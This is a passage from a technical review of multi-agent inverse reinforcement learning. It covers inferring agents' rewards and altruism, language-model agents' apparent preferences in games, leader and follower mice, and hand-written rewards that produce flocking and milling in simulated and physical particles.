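In all three conditions, the medic's estimated weight is too low for evacuation (0.25 to 0.28 instead of 0.63) and too high for waiting (0.23 to 0.27 instead of 0.03). This is probably because the medic often has to wait for the explorer before it can evacuate anyone. A medic rewarded for waiting behaves much like one that waits in order to evacuate, so it is hard to determine from the data how much weight belongs to each feature.

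Wu and colleagues also gave each agent the false belief that its teammate had exactly the opposite goals. The weights then failed to converge. If the medic expects the explorer to avoid evacuations, simulated evacuations become rare whatever the medic's own weights are, whereas the recordings contain about three per run. The method keeps changing the weights, but no change can remove this mismatch.

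That failure is easy to notice, but a milder mistake may just produce the wrong weights, as it did at the fork when A wrongly believed that B went left half the time. Wu and colleagues stress that the choice of profiles is crucial, and they suggest adding each round of learned rewards to the list until it stops changing. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (2025) takes a related approach and infers the agents' beliefs about one another's goals.

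In a final test, the demonstrators started out unsure of each other's goals and learned about them during the task. The method again reproduced their behaviour well, with differences of 2.55 for the medic and 2.63 for the explorer. The reported comparison covers only behaviour, and the earlier results show that a close match in behaviour is weak evidence about the weights.

### Separating altruism from self-interest

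An agent may help another because it likes the task or because it cares about the other agent. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to tell these apart. They write agent i's total reward in a group of n as

Rᵢ = rᵢ + (λᵢ / (n − 1)) × (sum of the other agents' r),

where rᵢ is the agent's own, "intrinsic" reward and λᵢ is its altruism. An agent with λ = 0 is selfish. At λ = 1 it values the others' average welfare as much as its own, and at λ = −1 it gains as much from their losses.

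Suppose a cook passes a plate to a colleague 73% of the time, which implies that passing is worth about 1 more to the cook than not passing. If passing gives the cook a and the colleague b, and the cook weights the colleague's reward by λ, we know only that a + λb = 1. A cook who enjoys passing plates (a = 1, λ = 0) therefore behaves the same as one who only wants to please (a = 0, λ = 1, b = 1). If the colleague is replaced by someone who has no use for plates (b = 0), the first cook still passes them 73% of the time, but the second does so only half the time. Varying the other agents' behaviour in this way is a familiar remedy. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that, under a rank condition, seeing each agent in two sufficiently different groups is enough to determine every λ exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant.

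They propose two ways to do the inference. One computes a quantal response equilibrium for each candidate set of rewards and checks how well it predicts the recordings. The other, which they prefer, first estimates a range of plausible policies from the recordings, without assuming anything about why the agents follow them. It then favours rewards under which each agent's policy is close to a softmax response to the others' policies. This avoids computing an equilibrium for every candidate and allows for agents that are somewhat out of equilibrium.

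The first test used randomly generated three-player games with 512 states and five actions. Four agents could form four possible groups of three, and every method received 200 trajectories of 1,000 steps in total. The table shows the error in altruism, scaled so that random guessing scores 1.

| | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Policies first | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Equilibrium computed | 0.040 | 0.059 |
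| MAMQL | – | 0.855 |
| MA-AIRL | – | 3.313 |

Villin and Dimitrakakis adapted MAMQL and MA-AIRL to the altruism model and gave them the true noise level, but MA-AIRL still did over three times worse than guessing. The equilibrium method scored surprisingly well with a single group, given that one group should leave the rewards ambiguous. The demonstrators did follow a quantal response equilibrium, so this method had the right model of their reasoning, and its assumptions about which rewards are plausible may have resolved the remaining ambiguity. In four-player games, it was less reliable and got worse with more data.

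These tests don't show what happens when the altruism model is wrong. The model assumes that the agents know one another's rewards and that each agent is equally altruistic towards everyone. A cook who helps friends and obstructs rivals breaks the second assumption. Comparing groups would then be misleading, because a difference in how the cook treats two colleagues would look like a difference in what the colleagues want. The theory also assumes that each set of rewards has only one noisy equilibrium, which is false in the example of the two hunters when there is little noise.

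### Changing the partners

A stronger test than either behaviour or correlation is to use the inferred rewards in a situation that the recordings don't cover. Villin and Dimitrakakis did this in a simulated kitchen based on the video game Overcooked. Three chefs worked in pairs. One earned a reward for delivering dishes, one for cooking and one for both. All were selfish or slightly hostile, with altruism between −0.25 and 0. They could get in each other's way, for instance by blocking the cooking pot.

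The researchers inferred the rewards from 1,000 trajectories. They then replaced one chef with an artificial partner that pursued the inferred rewards at a new level of altruism, from hostile to very generous. The remaining chef now followed only its own true reward. If the inferred rewards were right, a more altruistic partner should have made that chef better off, and by as much as a partner that used the true rewards would have.

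| | Error in intrinsic rewards | Error in the remaining chef's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Policies first, three pairs | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Policies first, one pair | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL | 0.330 | 0.450 |
| Behavioural cloning | – | 0.548 |

With recordings of all three pairs, the artificial partner behaved almost as it would have with the true rewards. With MAMQL's rewards, making the partner more altruistic did not help the chef and sometimes hurt it. The recordings could not have revealed this fault, because at an altruism of −0.1 a mistake about the other chef's reward counts only a tenth as much as a mistake about one's own, so it hardly affects behaviour. At an altruism of 1, it counts in full. MAMQL had recovered rewards well in its own tests, but it did not do so in this task, which requires separating one agent's rewards from another's.

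The best method seems to have succeeded more because of the intrinsic rewards than the altruism estimates. Its altruism error was 0.008 on the scale where guessing scores 1. If a guess means any number between −5 and 5, the range the researchers allowed, the typical error was about 0.26. That is as wide as the whole range the chefs' altruism values came from, so the estimates could show that the chefs were roughly selfish but probably not which of them was the most hostile.

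A learner that takes part in the game can itself change the demonstrator's situation. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies such a learner, for example a car that must work out where a pedestrian wants to go while both are crossing the same junction. The learner plays against the demonstrator, fits a reward to the behaviour it sees, adjusts its own behaviour and plays again. The learner's reward and the demonstrator's can be related in any way. However, the learner adjusts its behaviour to increase its own reward rather than to learn more about the demonstrator, so it may never create the situations that would distinguish between the demonstrator's possible motives.

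### Language-model agents

Agents built on large language models also interact in groups, but nobody has trained them on a written reward for the games in which researchers observe them. The nearest substitute for a true reward is an instruction. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) instructed three models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) to act on given preferences, then inferred the models' apparent preferences from their choices.

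The models played three games about shared resources, each lasting one to five rounds. The inferred reward had weights for the model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, the inequality between them and the effect on an environment. Other parameters accounted for noisy choices, impatience, short-sighted planning, repetition and random lapses, so that a mistake would not automatically count as a preference. Across 23 instructed profiles, the intended and inferred weights correlated at 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the game.

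The exact weights were less reliable. Models told to care only about the environment had an average inferred environmental weight of 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another. The models may not have followed the instruction, or the inference may have been wrong. Abels and colleagues found that the inferred weights predicted new choices better than the intended weights, even after they refitted the other parameters, so at least part of the gap seems to come from the models' behaviour.

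They also tested transfer by fitting the weights and other parameters in one game and predicting choices in another without refitting. In most cases, this was at least as accurate as assuming that the model perfectly pursued its instructions. Questionnaire-style choices transferred less well. Without instructions, all three models weighted their own and others' money about equally in such choices, but in the games they put almost all the weight on their own.

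The partners in these games were simple scripts whose rules the models knew in advance. This avoids the problem of beliefs, but no group behaviour could emerge. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, studied 400 pairs of agents, all copies of Llama-3.3-70B. Instructions made each agent cautious, neutral or bold. In each trial, the agents chose from nine locations, and those with more food also had a higher risk of a predator. Each agent completed 120 trials alone and then 60 with a partner. In the joint trials, the pair foraged at the midpoint of their two choices and shared the outcome equally.

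Partners moved towards each other's choices, as in an earlier experiment with 764 people. The researchers fitted three models to each agent, including one with a weight on the partner's outcome. That model fitted best for 53% of the agents and 68% of the people. The average weight was 0.21 for the agents and 0.34 for the people, and 42% of the agents had a weight of zero or less. These weights can't be checked against true values, as the instructions concerned only risk. They may also be hard to estimate, because partners who always receive the same amount can differ only in how they value it.

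The step-by-step data show a larger difference. People moved further when they were further from their partner, and they responded when the partner had just moved towards them. In the agents, the first effect was only a fifth as large and the second was undetectable. Okada and colleagues conclude that similar joint outcomes can arise from different social dynamics. Judging a reward only by how closely a simulated pair converges would miss this difference.

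Other researchers describe the agents' behaviour without a fixed reward. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, try to recognise the strategies that agents play. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) uses a payoff function that adds up an agent's own payoff, the others' payoffs and a penalty for acting differently from them, but the weights change from round to round. Between similar agents, the weight on the others' payoffs tends to grow until each agent pursues the group's total payoff. IRL normally assumes that the reward stays constant throughout a recording, so for agents like these it would return an average of early selfishness and later cooperation that might describe neither.

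## Pairs of mice: the rewards of leaders and followers

Most of the methods tested on software agents let the learners practise in a simulator. That is rarely possible with animals, because nobody knows enough about how one mouse responds to another to build a faithful simulator. An experiment usually provides only a fixed set of recordings. Zhang, Yang and colleagues designed the method in *MA-UITD* for such data. It infers a separate reward for each animal, needs no simulator, and can handle continuous movements as well as choices from a short list. They tested it on games with known rewards, then applied it to pairs of mice.

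### Successor features

The method relies on successor features, which are predictions of how much of each feature an agent will encounter in future. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes them as extending an older idea, in which an agent predicts how often it will visit each state. For an action a in state s, the successor features ψ(s, a) are the expected discounted totals of all the features if the agent takes that action now and then carries on as usual. They are the feature expectations of the maximum-margin methods, worked out separately for every state and action. If the reward is a weighted sum of features with weights w, then

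Q(s, a) = w·ψ(s, a).

This separates what is likely to happen from how much the agent cares about it. For example, suppose the two features are time in the left half of the arena and time close to the partner. Going left leads to expected totals of 5 and 2, and going right to totals of 1 and 4. A mouse that cares only about place, with weights of 1 and 0, values left at 5 and right at 1, while a mouse that cares only about company, with weights of 0 and 1, values them at 2 and 4. *Basis for Intentions* (2022) makes the same separation in single-agent IRL.

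In MA-UITD, all agents share a neural network that calculates features from the state, but each agent has its own weights and successor features. The reward depends only on the state the agent arrives in. In the mouse study, the state consists of the two animals' positions, so the reward cannot include a dislike of running.

### Averaging over the partner's actions

A mouse's future closeness to its partner depends on where the partner goes, which the mouse doesn't know when it chooses. Zhang and colleagues therefore average the successor features over the partner's likely actions:

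ψ̄(s, a) = Σ_b μ(b|s) ψ(s, a, b),

where μ(b|s) is the probability that the mouse gives to its partner's action b. (For continuous movements, an integral replaces the sum.) They call the result belief-conditioned successor features.

Suppose the expected total of closeness is 5 if both mice go the same way and 1 if they split up, and the partner goes left 80% of the time. Going left then has an average total of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2, and going right has 1.8, a difference of 2.4. If the mouse goes left 73% of the time, the log-odds of going left are about 1, so its weight on closeness is 1/2.4, or about 0.42. This calculation assumes the mouse has no other reason to go left. If it also likes the left side, the same choices imply a smaller weight on closeness.

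The formula allows for mistaken beliefs, or for a mouse that expects its partner to reason less far ahead than it does. But in their experiments, Zhang and colleagues assume that each agent's expectations match the other's recorded behaviour. They can then compute the average without a separate model of the partner, because the recordings already contain the partner's actions in the right proportions. Combined with the softmax rule, this assumption amounts to a quantal response equilibrium. The assumption is easier to defend for a pair that has worked together for a long time than for one that is still learning.

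Zhang and colleagues leave the joint inference of beliefs and rewards to future work, but Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024) had already inferred beliefs along with values in *Unveiling the latent dynamics in social cognition with multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning*. (A 2026 revision replaces "latent dynamics" in the title with "value functions".) Their model assumes that agents reason about each other's reasoning. In simulated cooperative foraging, the method recovered both the true values and the agents' beliefs about each other's strategies. When they applied it to monkeys in a non-cooperative task, the animals' inferred predictions of each other correlated with their social rank, which is some support from outside the model.

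### Two training losses

A loss is a number that training tries to reduce, and MA-UITD alternates between two of them. The behavioural loss is low when the agent's observed actions score higher than alternatives, where an action's score is w·ψ̄. With a short list of actions, the method can compare the observed action with every alternative. A continuous movement has infinitely many alternatives, so the method samples K of them from the movements that the same agent made at other moments. With a score of q₀ for the observed action and q₁ to q_K for the alternatives, the loss is

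−log [ exp(q₀) / (exp(q₀) + exp(q₁) + … + exp(q_K)) ].

If three alternatives all score 0, the loss is 1.39 when the observed action also scores 0 and 0.34 when it scores 2.

Because the alternatives are sampled this way, the loss on its own favours scores that reflect how much more common an action is in this state than in the recordings as a whole. An agent that goes left 73% of the time both at one fork and everywhere else would get equal scores for left and right at that fork. The inferred preference therefore includes an assumption about what counts as ordinary behaviour, as it did with the guppies' passive dynamics. To simulate the learned policies, Zhang and colleagues applied the scores to evenly spread candidate movements without correcting for how common each movement was, which may be one reason the results were weaker with continuous actions.

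The consistency loss requires predictions to agree from one step to the next:

ψ̄(s, a) ≈ φ(s′) + γ ψ̄(s′, a′),

where s′ and a′ are the recorded next state and the agent's next action, and φ(s′) is the list of features in that state. If the closeness feature is 0.6 at the next step and the predicted total from there is 4, then at γ = 0.9 the prediction now should be 0.6 + 3.6 = 4.2. Without this requirement, the network could learn any totals that explained the choices, whether or not they corresponded to features of actual states. With it, the method can calculate the immediate reward as w·φ(s). The recorded next states also take the place of known transition probabilities. Filos and colleagues introduced the single-agent version of this technique in 2021.

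Even together, the two losses don't determine a unique reward. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and look for a set of rewards compatible with the recordings, without claiming to find the unique true ones. They also warn that the estimates are unreliable in states the agents rarely visited.

### Three games with known rewards

The simulated tests used three two-player games. In Simple Spread, the agents cooperate to cover two landmarks. In Simple Push, one agent tries to reach a landmark while an adversary tries to push it away. In Gems, adapted from *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, each agent can collect a private gem worth 1, or the two can collect a purple gem together and get 6 each.

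Zhang and colleagues compared their method with the multi-agent adversarial method MA-AIRL and with MAMQL, both of which use extra simulator runs. They gave all three methods the same information about states and actions and tuned the settings of each. The table shows the average true reward per episode when the agents chose from a list of actions.

| | Spread | Push, adversary | Push, other agent | Gems |
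|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | −21.6 | 0.72 | −7.23 | 3.58 |
| MA-UITD | −21.8 | 0.59 | −7.32 | 2.95 |
| MA-AIRL | −22.1 | −0.04 | −7.89 | 0.52 |
| MAMQL | −28.1 | 0.47 | −7.44 | 2.59 |

MA-UITD came closest to the demonstrators in every case, although its lead over MA-AIRL in Spread was small. The methods differed much more in the rewards they inferred. The next table gives the linear correlation between the inferred and true rewards on 500 held-out episodes.

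| | Spread | Push, adversary | Push, other agent | Gems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MA-UITD | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| MA-AIRL | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| MAMQL | −0.14 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| MA-UITD, continuous actions | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.65 |

In Gems, MAMQL's agents behaved much like the demonstrators, but the reward it inferred had almost no correlation with the true one. Purple gems made up 51% of those its agents collected, against 50% for the demonstrators and 45% for MA-UITD. MAMQL's inventors had reported much more accurate rewards in their own tests, so a method's ranking seems to depend a good deal on who runs the comparison and on which tasks.

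The choice of inputs also contributed to the correlation of 0.94 in Spread. The reward network received the two agents' distances to the landmarks and to each other, quantities that a reward for covering landmarks would naturally use. Researchers studying an animal don't know in advance which quantities its reward depends on.

With continuous actions, the correlations ranged from 0.34 for the adversary in Push to 0.83 in Spread. At 0.34, the inferred reward accounts for about 11% of the variation in the true one. The rank correlations were between 0.29 and 0.40. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many moments had nearly the same true reward, so small errors were enough to put them in the wrong order. That is plausible, but it also means the method is better at finding large differences in reward than small ones.

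### Earning more than the demonstrators

In the continuous version of Gems, the learned agents averaged 3.98 and the demonstrators 3.34. Zhang and colleagues describe the learned policies as matching the demonstrators. The learned policies performed at least as well, but they probably behaved differently.

By a rough calculation, an average of 3.34 implies that the demonstrators shared the purple gem in about 52% of episodes, and an average of 3.98 implies about 63%. This assumes that every episode ends with one gem or the other, and that one ending with a private gem is worth about half a point per agent. The half-point figure comes from the version with a list of actions, where MA-AIRL's agents collected only private gems and averaged 0.52.

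These agents earn more reward but are not faithful copies, like the keep-away adversary that outplayed the one it was meant to imitate. Comparing how often each outcome occurs would test imitation better than comparing total reward.

Gems is an awkward test because half the recordings show fully cooperative pairs and half show fully competitive ones, while the method assumes that a single stable policy produced them all. At the start of an episode, an agent can't tell from the positions which kind of pair it belongs to. If half the agents initially head for the purple gem, and each expects its partner to do so half the time, the method would treat the even split as indifference. It would then estimate that half a chance of the purple gem is worth about as much as a private gem, and so value the purple gem at about 2 instead of 6. Later moves reduce the error by showing which kind of pair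 it is, but mixing animals with different habits, or sessions from different stages of learning, could still distort a real study in the same way.

The learned agents also usually earned no more reward than the demonstrators. In the continuous version of Spread, they averaged −36.8, compared with −33.3 for the demonstrators. In Push, the learned adversary scored −2.29 and the other learned agent scored −8.61, compared with −0.06 and −6.71 for their demonstrators.

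### A task for two mice

The mouse recordings come from a foraging task that Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Asymmetric Social Representations in the Prefrontal Cortex for Cooperative Behavior*. Two mice had to go to the same reward zone for either to receive a reward. With training, the pairs developed stable roles, with one mouse leading and the other following. These roles predicted how quickly a pair learned the task.

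Zhang and colleagues used the positions of the animals' necks as the state and each mouse's own change of position as its action. Because an unrestricted reward could depend on almost anything, they limited it to the sum of three parts:

reward = f(own position) + g(partner's position) + h(distance between the two).

Neural networks supplied eight features for each position and four for the distance. The method could therefore find any smooth preference for certain places without dividing the arena into bins, but it couldn't find motives based on factors such as speed, heading or the time since the last reward.

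The leaders' inferred rewards depended mainly on their own position. The followers' rewards depended more on distance from their partner than on position, and rose steeply when the partner was close. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the leader heads for particular places and the follower wants to stay near the leader.

The researchers compared leaders and followers at one distance, 0.07 on their scale, and found that followers valued closeness more (P = 0.026). With only five pairs, the size of the effect is very uncertain, and the 95% interval implied by this P value runs from about 20% to about 180% of the estimated difference. A test that used only the direction of the difference in each pair could not have given a P value below 0.0625, even if all five pairs agreed, so the result depends on the t-test's assumption that such differences follow a normal distribution. The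 P value is also too low if the researchers chose the distance after seeing the curves.

### Wanting company or using a guide

A mouse that wants only the reward in the zone has a good reason to stay close to a partner that knows where to go, so the steep rise in the followers' reward need not mean that they like company. Such a mouse would stay close to get the reward, just as the simulated swimmer keeps 1.5 body lengths behind its neighbour to save energy.

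The three-part sum makes it hard to separate these motives. Because h depends only on distance, closeness has the same value in a reward zone as in an empty corner, but the experimenters rewarded it only in a zone. The sum could not exactly represent a follower that cared only about being in the right zone with its partner, and part of that goal could appear as a general liking for closeness.

Switching off the rewards and leaving the mice in the arena could help to distinguish the two explanations. A follower that valued company would keep following, while one that used its partner as a guide should gradually stop. Pairing two leaders or two followers would also show whether the inferred preferences belong to the individual mice or to the roles they had settled into.

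The leaders' apparent indifference to distance is even less certain. If the follower comes along wherever the leader goes, the leader's expected total closeness is about the same for every destination, perhaps 4.5 on both the left and the right. A weight on closeness then adds the same amount to both options, so the leader's choices don't reveal it. MA-UITD's training penalises large weights, which would tend to push such a weight towards zero. A leader that strongly liked company could therefore appear to care only about place. Evidence against this has to come from moments when the follower lags behind and the leader either waits or carries on.

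The comparison is also somewhat circular. The mice were labelled "leader" and "follower" based on how they moved, and if a mouse tends to move towards its partner, IRL will tend to infer a reward for being near that partner. The analysis of pigeons was harder because it tried to identify leaders from the reward weights. IRL did not discover the roles of the mice, but it adds an estimate of how each mouse weighs its location against being near its partner.

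The mouse results consist only of inferred rewards, with no known rewards to compare them with, so predicting behaviour that the method had not seen would be a useful check. Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this for individual mice in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*. Their models predicted held-out actions and generated long stretches of behaviour that resembled the real animals' performance. The inferred rewards could change over time. Mice hunting crickets switched between a small set of objectives during a trial, and mice learning a labyrinth gradually came to value different things. MA-UITD gives each mouse one fixed reward, so it could not have shown such changes.

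### Values and brain activity

Brain recordings could provide evidence beyond behaviour. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* describes a way to get such evidence for a single agent. The method infers the agent's reward and its understanding of the task from behaviour, then looks for both in its neural activity. It recovered the right answers in tests on simulated agents that performed a foraging task imperfectly.

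Zhang and colleagues suggest using inferred rewards to analyse neural recordings, but they didn't compare the rewards they inferred with brain activity. Cheng and colleagues made such a comparison in the same foraging task, using values inferred by a different multi-agent IRL method. They recorded activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, using calcium imaging, which shows active neurons through changes in fluorescence. They report that the inferred values were "decodable" from this activity, meaning that a statistical model could use it to estimate them.

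This evidence goes beyond behaviour, but it supports the earlier method's values, not MA-UITD's rewards. Successful decoding is also a fairly weak test of any particular value function. Cheng and colleagues found that the same brain area represents the partner's position relative to the animal, so a value calculated from the animals' positions may be decodable simply because the positions are. A stronger test would compare several candidate value functions, or look for moments when the partner is in the same relative position but the inferred value differs.

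Neural data could in principle settle some questions that behaviour leaves open. In the earlier example of the bird flying from its nest to a feeder via a hedge, the original and shaped rewards produce the same flight. If the feeder is worth 10 and γ is 0.9, the hedge has a value of 10 under the original reward, because the bird is about to reach the feeder. Under the shaped reward, the last step brings only 10 − 5 = 5, so the hedge has a value of 5. The activity of neurons that respond more strongly to higher values could therefore be evidence for one reward over the other, provided that the researchers knew how activity related to value.

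Some neural signals would not help. Many dopamine neurons respond to the reward prediction error, which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value of the old one. A shaping term changes the reward and the values by amounts that cancel in this sum. For a bird that knows what to expect on this route, the prediction error is zero at every step under both rewards, so we could not tell the two rewards apart even with perfect recordings of prediction errors.

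Changing brain activity can show whether it contributes to a behaviour. When Cheng and colleagues disrupted activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, the mice cooperated less well, particularly if the disrupted animal was the follower. The disruption also changed how much the mice relied on cues about themselves and about their partners. A next step could be to apply MA-UITD separately to recordings with and without the disruption. If the followers' inferred reward for closeness changed while their preferences for places stayed the same, the result would link the reward for closeness to the medial prefrontal cortex. Breeding worms without AFD neurons similarly linked those neurons to the worms' use of the rate of warming.

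## Rewards written by hand: the forward route to flocking and foraging

The main rival to inverse reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction, from a reward to a pattern. Researchers write a simple reward, train a group of agents on it by forward reinforcement learning, and see whether the pattern appears. They therefore know the agents' reward, but it may have nothing to do with what real animals want.

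### Prey that avoid capture

Li, Li and Zhao (2023), in *Predator-prey survival pressure is sufficient to evolve swarming behaviors*, trained three predators and ten prey together in a simulated square whose opposite edges join. When a predator touched a prey, the predator received a reward of 1 and the prey received −1. Both also received a small penalty for accelerating and turning. No part of the reward referred to other prey, whereas some earlier rewards had penalised agents for losing their neighbours, which practically builds the flock into the objective.

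Over 2,000 training episodes, the alignment between nearest neighbours rose from 0.65, about the value for random headings, to 0.82. The average distance to the nearest neighbour fell from 22% to 19% of the largest possible distance. If every pair of neighbours had the same angle between their headings, 0.82 would mean a fairly loose 70° or so. Established flocks reached 0.96, or about 33°. Prey trained without predators showed no change in either measure, so the movement penalty alone doesn't explain the flocking.

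Mi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, used the same rewards to study how avoiding capture leads prey to flock. They analysed individual prey with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to a network's output. The position of the nearest predator had the most influence on how a prey turned. They then retrained the prey with some inputs missing. The prey still aligned without their neighbours' headings, but lost all coordination without relative positions.

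To get from the individual to the group, Mi and colleagues drew what they call an agent response map. They placed an imaginary prey, invisible to the real ones, at every point in the arena and recorded how the trained network would make it turn. The response changed abruptly along the boundary of the predators' Voronoi diagram, where the two nearest predators are equally far away. Prey on either side turned towards this boundary and then moved along it. Their average distance from it settled at about 0.05, compared with about 0.10 for three rule-based flocking models. (This comparison says little if the rule-based models did not respond to predators, as the standard Vicsek model does not.)

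On this account, the prey gather because they are all avoiding the same predators and end up in the same narrow places. An IRL method with features for distance and alignment could easily wrongly attribute the gathering to a reward for being near other prey.

The explanation has some gaps. A single predator in open water has no Voronoi boundary, yet Li and colleagues found that prey trained with one predator still flocked, though more slowly. This may be because their arena wraps round, so prey that flee in opposite directions meet on the far side.

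Trained prey also stayed aligned after the researchers removed the predators. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the prey are not simply fleeing in the same direction. However, the simulation represents missing predators with zeros, and a relative position of zero also describes a predator at the prey's own location. The prey may therefore have been reacting as if predators were still present.

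The prey swirled, or milled, in a walled arena where touching a wall carried a penalty of 0.1. Li and colleagues, who used no such penalty, saw flocking and crowding at the walls but no swirling. The prey still swirled when Mi and colleagues removed any sense of the predators' direction by setting the nearest predator's relative position to zero. The network's estimate of future reward was lower near the walls, which suggests that the prey circle to keep moving without hitting anything.

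### Staying near the centre of a group

Swirling also appears without predators or walls. In *Why animals swirl and how they group*, Nuzhin, Panov and Brilliantov (2021) considered IRL but wrote explicit rules instead, so that they could vary what the animals sense and how they can move.

The first experiments used one follower that earned rewards for staying within a certain range of distances from a moving leader. A follower that could sense its own speed and accelerate without limit waited until the leader had moved away, then made a long jump. With limited acceleration, it followed a smooth path. A follower that could sense its acceleration but not its speed flew in loops around the leader's path. The reward was the same in all three cases, so predicting behaviour from a reward also requires knowing the agent's body and senses. Likewise, IRL can infer the wrong reward from an animal's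 behaviour if the model of its body is wrong.

Nuzhin and colleagues then simulated 100 identical agents. Each received a reward for being within a target distance of the group's centre and a penalty if a neighbour came too close. An agent outside the target distance received a reward for moving towards the centre. The agents began to circle from every starting arrangement the researchers tried, although they earned no reward for circling. They needed to sense a good deal about the group, including its direction of travel and whether they were approaching its centre. When their perception range was much smaller than the group, they moved chaotically.

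The researchers also exposed the swarm to a simulated wind. The trained swarm drifted up to 100 times less than an untrained one, which they believe proves that swirling protects animals from being blown away. But the untrained agents' actions did not depend on anything they sensed, so the difference could come from training in general. A better comparison would be a group trained to stay together without swirling. The reward also did not favour holding a position, since agents that drift together stay close to their common centre. Wind resistance may be a useful side effect of swirling without being the reason animals swirl.

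A forward experiment also depends on whether training finds a good policy. Nuzhin and colleagues checked this with groups of two to four spheres moving through a viscous fluid, where they could calculate the arrangement that wastes the least energy. The learned arrangements were practically the same as the calculated ones.

### Real particles that look for food

Löffler, Panizon and Bechinger (2023), in *Collective foraging of active particles trained by reinforcement learning*, trained physical particles instead of simulated ones. They used 30 silica spheres, each about 6 micrometres wide with a carbon cap on one side. A laser heated the cap, which made the surrounding liquid separate and pushed the particle along. A computer tracked the particles and calculated what each would see in a 180° field of view, allowing for objects hidden behind its neighbours. Every ten seconds, a neural network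 shared by all the particles chose whether each one went straight, left or right.

The food was a virtual circle 80 micrometres wide. A particle received a reward of 1 for each step inside it and nothing elsewhere. The food lasted about 15 minutes on average, then reappeared in a new place. Training took about 60 hours.

The trained particles travelled to new food as an aligned flock and milled once they arrived. Löffler and colleagues attribute the flocking to particles at the back, up to 10% of the total, whose view of the food was blocked and for whom following others was a good way to reach it. The network's estimates of future reward were indeed higher near other particles, even when little food was in view. The other particles may have flocked simply because they shared a destination, as may guppies swimming to a shelter.

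The particles milled partly because they could not stop, so they had to keep turning to stay in the circle. They all turned the same way because they shared a network, and training had settled on one direction by chance. Particles with separate networks might not have all turned the same way.

The particles also milled when the researchers took the food away. The rotation order parameter reached 0.6, similar to its value inside the food. Löffler and colleagues propose that particles that cannot see food follow those in front, which can close the flock into a ring.

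This would be a difficult case for IRL. In the recordings without food, the particles received no reward. Given only those recordings and features describing neighbours, an IRL method would probably infer a reward for staying near others or for circling. The particles had learned to follow others because doing so used to lead to food.

### From a sufficient reward to the actual one

A successful forward experiment shows that a reward is sufficient for a pattern, given the agents' bodies, senses, surroundings and way of learning, but not that the observed animals have that reward. Milling, for example, can result from avoiding walls and predators, from staying near a group's centre or from looking for food. It can also result without any reward, from the zone rules that control the simulated fish in the neural-network study.

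Flocking and grouping have at least as many possible causes. *Predator confusion is sufficient to evolve swarming behavior* (2012) reports that prey evolve to swarm if groups confuse their predators. *Evolution of swarming behavior is shaped by how predators attack* (2013) examines the selfish herd hypothesis, in which each animal tries to keep others between itself and the predator.

Brambati, Celani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to flock in open space by avoiding collisions and staying together*, needed no predators. The cost to each agent depended only on its average distance d from its neighbours:

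cost = 1/d − 2/√d.

The cost is lowest at d = 1, rising gently as the neighbours get further away and steeply when they get very close. At each step, the agents chose how to combine aligning with their neighbours and moving towards them. When the cost penalised only large distances, they mostly moved towards each other and formed a compact but disordered swarm. Adding the penalty for crowding produced a flock of 100 agents with an order parameter of about 0.95. Alignment was not in the reward, although it was among the available actions. The pigeon model's separate feature for alignment could therefore reflect behaviour that birds need only to stay close without colliding.

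A forager may respond to other animals only because they provide information about where food is. In *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging* (Muñoz-Gil, Lopez-Incera and colleagues, 2026), simulated foragers received a reward of 1 for each target they found. They could not see the targets, but they could see other foragers in a narrow cone ahead and whether any of them had just found one. With a short visual range, they searched as if they were alone. Above a threshold, about six step lengths in one setting, they kept turning at random until they saw a successful forager, then headed straight for it. They found more targets and formed clusters. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues suggest that much behaviour attributed to social drives may be a by-product of looking for resources.

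Seeing a pattern helps to choose between such explanations only if the pattern is more likely under one than another. Suppose two rewards seem equally plausible as explanations of milling, one for staying near the group's centre and one for avoiding walls and predators. If both always produce milling in a tank, seeing fish mill there leaves the odds at 1 to 1. If the first produces milling in open water 90% of the time and the second only 10%, seeing the fish mill in open water changes the odds to 9 to 1 in favour of the first.

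Nuzhin and colleagues hypothesise that evolution has encoded the reward rules in their model in animals' genes, while each animal learns the behaviour for itself. They simulate only the learning. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may not match how swarming evolved.

### Using each route to check the other

IRL infers the reward from the animals' own movements, so it can reject a reward that produces a realistic flock but predicts the wrong turns for individual birds. But the inferred reward depends on the features the researcher chose and on the assumption that the animals choose nearly optimally. The forward route needs neither, but it does not fit its reward to the animals' movements.

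Forward-trained groups whose social behaviour is only a by-product would make good tests of IRL. A researcher could record the hidden-target foragers and give an IRL method features for both neighbours and targets. If the method put most of the weight on neighbours, we should be suspicious when we use the same method to conclude that guppies value company. Repeating the test without the target feature would show what the method infers when the researcher hasn't thought of the real motive.

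Researchers can also compare a hand-written reward with an inferred one. For example, they can use the maximum-entropy model to test how well a hand-written reward for finding food and an inferred reward for staying close each predict the same held-out tracks. For a fair comparison, the hand-written reward needs some tuning and should be less crude than the one in the 2017 swarm study.

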